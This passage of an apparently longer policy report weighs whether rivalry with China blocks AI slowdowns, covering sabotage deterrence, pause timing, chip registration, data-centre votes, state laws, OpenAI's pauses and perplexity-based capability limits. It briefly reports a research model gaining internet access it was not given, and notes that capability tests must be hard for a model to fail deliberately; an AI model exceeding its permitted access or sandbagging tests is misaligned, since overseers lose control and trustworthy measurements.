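Multiplying these three estimates gives a chance of about 25% that the scheme would slow AI down. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

There are serious objections to each claim. China might not expect to lose its power, because even a superintelligent rival would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. It might also prefer to copy American AI quickly instead of attacking. If it did attack, it would find it hard to decide when, because AI projects grow gradually without crossing an obvious line. The United States might then move its data centres underground or spread training across many sites.

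Delaney responds to some of these objections by arguing that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that small attacks could show where the limit lies before anyone fires a missile. Delaney also argues that data centres are vulnerable now, and that protecting them would take time that China could use to catch up.

Attacks on nuclear programmes give mixed evidence about whether sabotage works. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to make bomb material. An attack on a data centre might similarly delay one project and make the next harder to detect.

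The scheme also creates awkward incentives. Delaney points out that its supporters should want data centres in remote places, where attacks would kill fewer people, and shouldn't want the strongest possible security, because rivals need to see what is going on. But weak security would make it easier for criminals or other governments to steal a dangerous model. A country that had stopped under threat would still want to know whether its rival had stopped too, so Delaney thinks lasting restraint would depend on verification, with or without sabotage.

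### When a pause is worth most

Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that this was because a pause is worth more later, when AI can automate much of AI research and progress becomes very fast. If developers had only two months to make a dangerous new system safe, four extra months would triple their time, but it would add only about 7% if they had five years.

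Shulman also expects clearer evidence of danger to create more political support. He worries that an early, voluntary pause would use up support that will matter more later, and would give influence to the companies and countries that care least about the risks. The proposed pause restricted only training, so countries that ignored it could have caught up, while those that observed it could still have added chips. He would prefer an international deal that controls the pace during the most dangerous period, and said he might feel differently about an early pause if it bound all the great powers.

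The period he had in mind may be getting closer. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

Supporters of an immediate halt reply that clear evidence may not come in time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects merely preparing to stop later, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The disagreement is partly about how AI will fail, since waiting gives governments better evidence only if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents before a failure too severe to recover from.

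Shulman accepts that the great powers would have to work out how to check compliance well before a pause, and the nuclear precedents support this. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their missiles in 1972 partly because each could already count the other's launchers by satellite. Training inspectors and building a register of chips would take longer than the few weeks in which a crisis can create the will for an agreement.

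Delay would also make the chips harder to find. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and no chips wear out. If governments started registering all new chips today, unregistered chips would make up an eighth of the stock in three years. If they waited three years, inspectors would have to trace the entire stock. Registration carries some risk, since a state that learns its rival is close behind may take fewer precautions, but registering chips doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

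Few of these preparations have been made. Talks between the United States and China will cover testing methods and a way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shulman had praised a 2023 American order that required companies to tell the government about training powerful new models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed a weaker order. According to Ferguson, it asks some companies to submit new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. Neither order gave other countries a way to check what American companies were doing.

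## Public opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026, and what it has changed

The United States and China have agreed on very little that would slow AI down, so most restraint so far has come from voters, legislators and companies acting within their own countries. In the United States, that restraint starts with public concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said too fast.

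### Caution and its price

In 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast and 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

People could answer these questions in favor of caution without giving anything up. A Politico poll the same month included a trade-off. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over other countries.

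This suggests that fear of a rival weakens public resistance before any politician has to override it. It doesn't show how many people would support a slowdown that also bound China, as most treaty proposals would.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents were probably more urban and better educated than average. Europeans' views seem closer to Americans'. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of adults in both Italy and the United States were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life.

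If the Chinese figure is roughly right, Beijing faces little pressure from its own citizens to slow down, and those who did object would have few ways to turn their objection into law. So Americans who want both countries to slow down can't count on a similar movement in China.

Many people who want AI to slow down must also be using it, since OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A person can reasonably keep using AI while wanting a rule that slows everyone, because giving up a chatbot means losing a useful tool and barely slows the technology. But continued use deprives opponents of the leverage that Americans had over CFCs when they stopped buying spray cans, and AI companies can see that their products are popular even though the public is uneasy.

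### Forty votes out of forty-one

Opponents of AI have had the most success against data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the developers in 40, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Ohio held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

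Many of the restrictions on data centres passed by wide margins. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) reports that they won 82% of the vote in Granville, Ohio, 74% in Pataskala and 65% in Defiance. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project.

Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). A citizens' initiative bypasses legislators, who often voted against their district's majority in Matsusaka's study.

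Towns that organised a vote were probably more hostile to data centres than average, so the score of 40 to 1 overstates national opposition. But in an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

Offers of money have not won people over. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported that Trump's "data center dividend" seemed to have backfired. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reported that Trump also told communities that refuse data centres that they "want to end up being backwards and poor". He was applying the argument from competition to towns, but hardly any of the towns that voted in November found it persuasive.

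Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and who gets to decide. The votes are therefore strong evidence that people don't want to live near a data centre, but weak evidence that they want less capable AI.

### Whether the projects stopped or moved

Opponents had already stopped many data center projects before the election. Relae, a company that tracks cancellations, counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally rejected seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned value of the canceled projects at $64 billion.

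Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put cancellations in the same quarter at about $130 billion, twice as much. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, which may explain part of the gap. Heatmap also found that developers had cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition during the year.

The trend is less clear in counts that include delays. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) reports 45 for the second quarter.

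Heatmap counted $260 billion of cancellations, equal to about a third of the $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on AI and data centres in 2026. This doesn't mean that opponents prevented a third of that spending, because developers would have spread the cost of the cancelled projects over several years and can often build elsewhere.

*Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) gives an example from Boulder City, Nevada. In May the city's planning commission voted 6 to 1 against a data centre on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The bureau is considering at least 35 other applications related to data centres in six western states.

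Some states have also become regulatory havens. A 2025 law in West Virginia exempts certain large data centres from county and municipal rules, so a town that banned them would have little power to enforce the ban. Louisiana changed its zoning rules and offered a tax exemption to win a Meta project now worth more than $50 billion. Kump points out that nearly a quarter of people in the surrounding parish live in poverty. Many of them want the project, but a poor area also loses more than a rich one by refusing.

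Total construction had not slowed by the autumn. Davis and Olson reported in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026) that the United States might add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, despite more than 300 local moratoriums. Nearly half of that was already at an advanced stage of construction. New York's statewide pause on environmental permits for larger facilities had delayed nearly one gigawatt, or about 2% of the expected addition.

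Other industry data also show strong construction. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, described record construction in the first half of the year, with only 1.4% of space vacant in the main markets. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* found that construction starts were still rising. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, warned in July that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 might be finished late, but shortages of equipment and electricity cause delays as well as public opposition.

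Up to the election, then, local opposition had affected where companies built much more than how much they built. The argument from competition predicts this when each town can refuse projects only within its own borders.

The spread of the moratoriums fits Hanson's theory of copying better. American communities passed 8 in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that governments increasingly restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, so they must be reacting partly to what happened elsewhere. But the pressure has come more from residents than from elites, and it has led towns to turn down investment that their neighbours might take.

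### What the midterms changed

State governments can block data centres across much more land than towns can. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature passes protections for water, electricity, air and property rights. Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, also supports a moratorium. So do the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity.

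Abbott had partly given way to public opposition before he lost. In 2025 he called Texas the epicentre of AI development, but in September 2026 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. Few states had more investment to lose, so his reversal is good evidence that an elected politician may fear voters more than losing business to other states.

AI also became a more prominent issue. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, although only 1% had named AI as the country's biggest issue in the Echelon poll in June. Much of this difference arises because a person can call several issues major but can name only one as the biggest.

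Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. AI probably wasn't the main reason. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry spent millions with little success, which may make politicians less afraid of them.

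Some leading House Democrats now want a national moratorium on new data centres. Trump could veto a moratorium, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

### From fewer buildings to less capable AI

Restricting where companies can build data centres doesn't directly limit how capable AI becomes, but a large enough shortage of data centres would leave companies with less compute for training.

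A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose restrictions cover a share c of planned capacity, and developers move a fraction r of it elsewhere in the country. The country loses c(1 − r) of the computing power it would have had. If computing power would otherwise double every year, losing a share x of it sets the country back by

log₂[1 / (1 − x)] years

With Goldman Sachs's 45% as c, the results are:

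| Blocked capacity that moves elsewhere | Computing power lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | under 2 months |
| 50% | 22.5% | 4 months |
| None | 45% | 10 months |

These figures overstate the effect because they ignore data centres that already exist. Companies could also protect their training, at least for a while, by leaving less computing capacity for customers. On the other hand, states that haven't yet restricted data centres might copy those that have, which would raise c and leave fewer places to move to.

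Ten months would matter in a close race, and Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed model. The worry that local refusals could help China therefore has some basis, although Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. The worry is much weaker if most blocked projects move elsewhere.

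### Laws without a ceiling

State laws aimed at AI itself have so far mostly required companies to be open about their risks. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

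None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. Their penalties are also small for the companies they cover. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

Stronger proposals have been vetoed or weakened. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and ignored how people used them, but he also began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. The first version of New York's law was also tougher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble the law California enacted.

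Legislators therefore seem willing to make leading companies disclose more, but so far unwilling to make them stop. This fits the conditional thesis fairly well, although part of the explanation is also that New York deliberately copied California.

The federal government has tried to prevent even these laws. In 2025 Trump's allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, arguing partly that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

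Trump gives the same reason for refusing to slow AI down. Fortune reported in October that he thought doing so would give China an advantage. This clearly affects policy if he believes it, and the Politico poll suggests that the argument appeals to many of his voters. But his government has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China, which is hard to explain if he fears Chinese AI more than anything else. He also listens to companies that would lose money from regulation, so rivalry with China is probably only part of his motive.

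The European Union has retreated more clearly. Its AI Act was due to impose duties from August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An amendment that took effect in July postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

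Supporters of the delay said that Europe had to become more competitive. They also pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, so competition may have been only one reason for the delay. Even if it was the main reason, it delayed rules on how organisations use AI, which would have done little to limit the capability of the best models.

The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from December 2026. Almost everyone objected to these apps, and no country expected to lose power by banning them. But Europe loosened its rules in areas where companies complained of falling behind.

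### OpenAI's two pauses

Leaders of some AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Fortune. OpenAI has gone further and twice briefly stopped some of its work.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

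OpenAI paused voluntarily in September, without waiting for its rivals. The immediate cause was a failure of its own security, although public pressure may have encouraged it to react strongly. Concern about AI had surged that month after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction.

OpenAI directly lost only eleven days, about an eighth of the three-month gap that Raschka calculated. It also accepted some lasting restrictions. Its most capable models now train without live internet access, and the company reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff or the public.

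These pauses are evidence against the most extreme version of the strong thesis, in which a company can't stop even for a few days. They don't show that a company could hold back for a year while others continued. A short pause can even be in a company's commercial interest, since an escaped model might lead to lawsuits and much stricter regulation.

### A limit that every company would share

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

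The proposal needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N positions is

exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. An agreement could prohibit companies from training models whose perplexity on a given set of texts is below a certain level.

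Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem because a company could leave its model's perplexity unchanged and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at mathematics, hacking or AI research, so the limit would change companies' methods more than it reduced their progress.

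A broad set of tests would be harder to game, though companies would have to keep replacing tests as models mastered them. The tests would also need to be hard for a model to fail deliberately.

Unlike the pauses, this proposal doesn't ask any company to hold back alone, so it could work if the companies are in a stag hunt. OpenAI has given up nothing for it so far, and a company could propose such limits to improve its reputation while expecting no agreement. But Kaplan's quick reply is a hopeful sign, since Anthropic disputed the measure without rejecting the idea of pacing.

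An agreement among American companies alone would leave out Chinese developers. It might also need the government's approval, because American competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to restrict their products as illegal. Voters can't easily judge a limit on perplexity, but they could matter by electing a government that makes companies' promises binding on all of them.

### When a government punishes a refusal

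Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can also come under pressure from its own government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the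 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case partly supports the argument from competition. A government competing with foreign armies has a reason to make its companies supply whatever it thinks it needs, and it can punish a company that refuses even when no commercial rival could. But the Pentagon was also defending the principle that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the military uses what it buys, and that principle would matter even without foreign rivals.

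Anthropic acted alone in refusing, and its refusal didn't keep AI out of the armed forces. Soon after the break, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, although it said its contract contained similar limits. Anthropic's position may have influenced OpenAI's terms if those limits hold, but otherwise the military will have lost little except its preferred supplier.

The penalty didn't ruin Anthropic either. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and the designation could cost it more by driving away other military contractors. But in November investors paid about $81 billion for its shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic could refuse because it had so many other customers, and refusing would have been much harder for a company that depended on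 military contracts.
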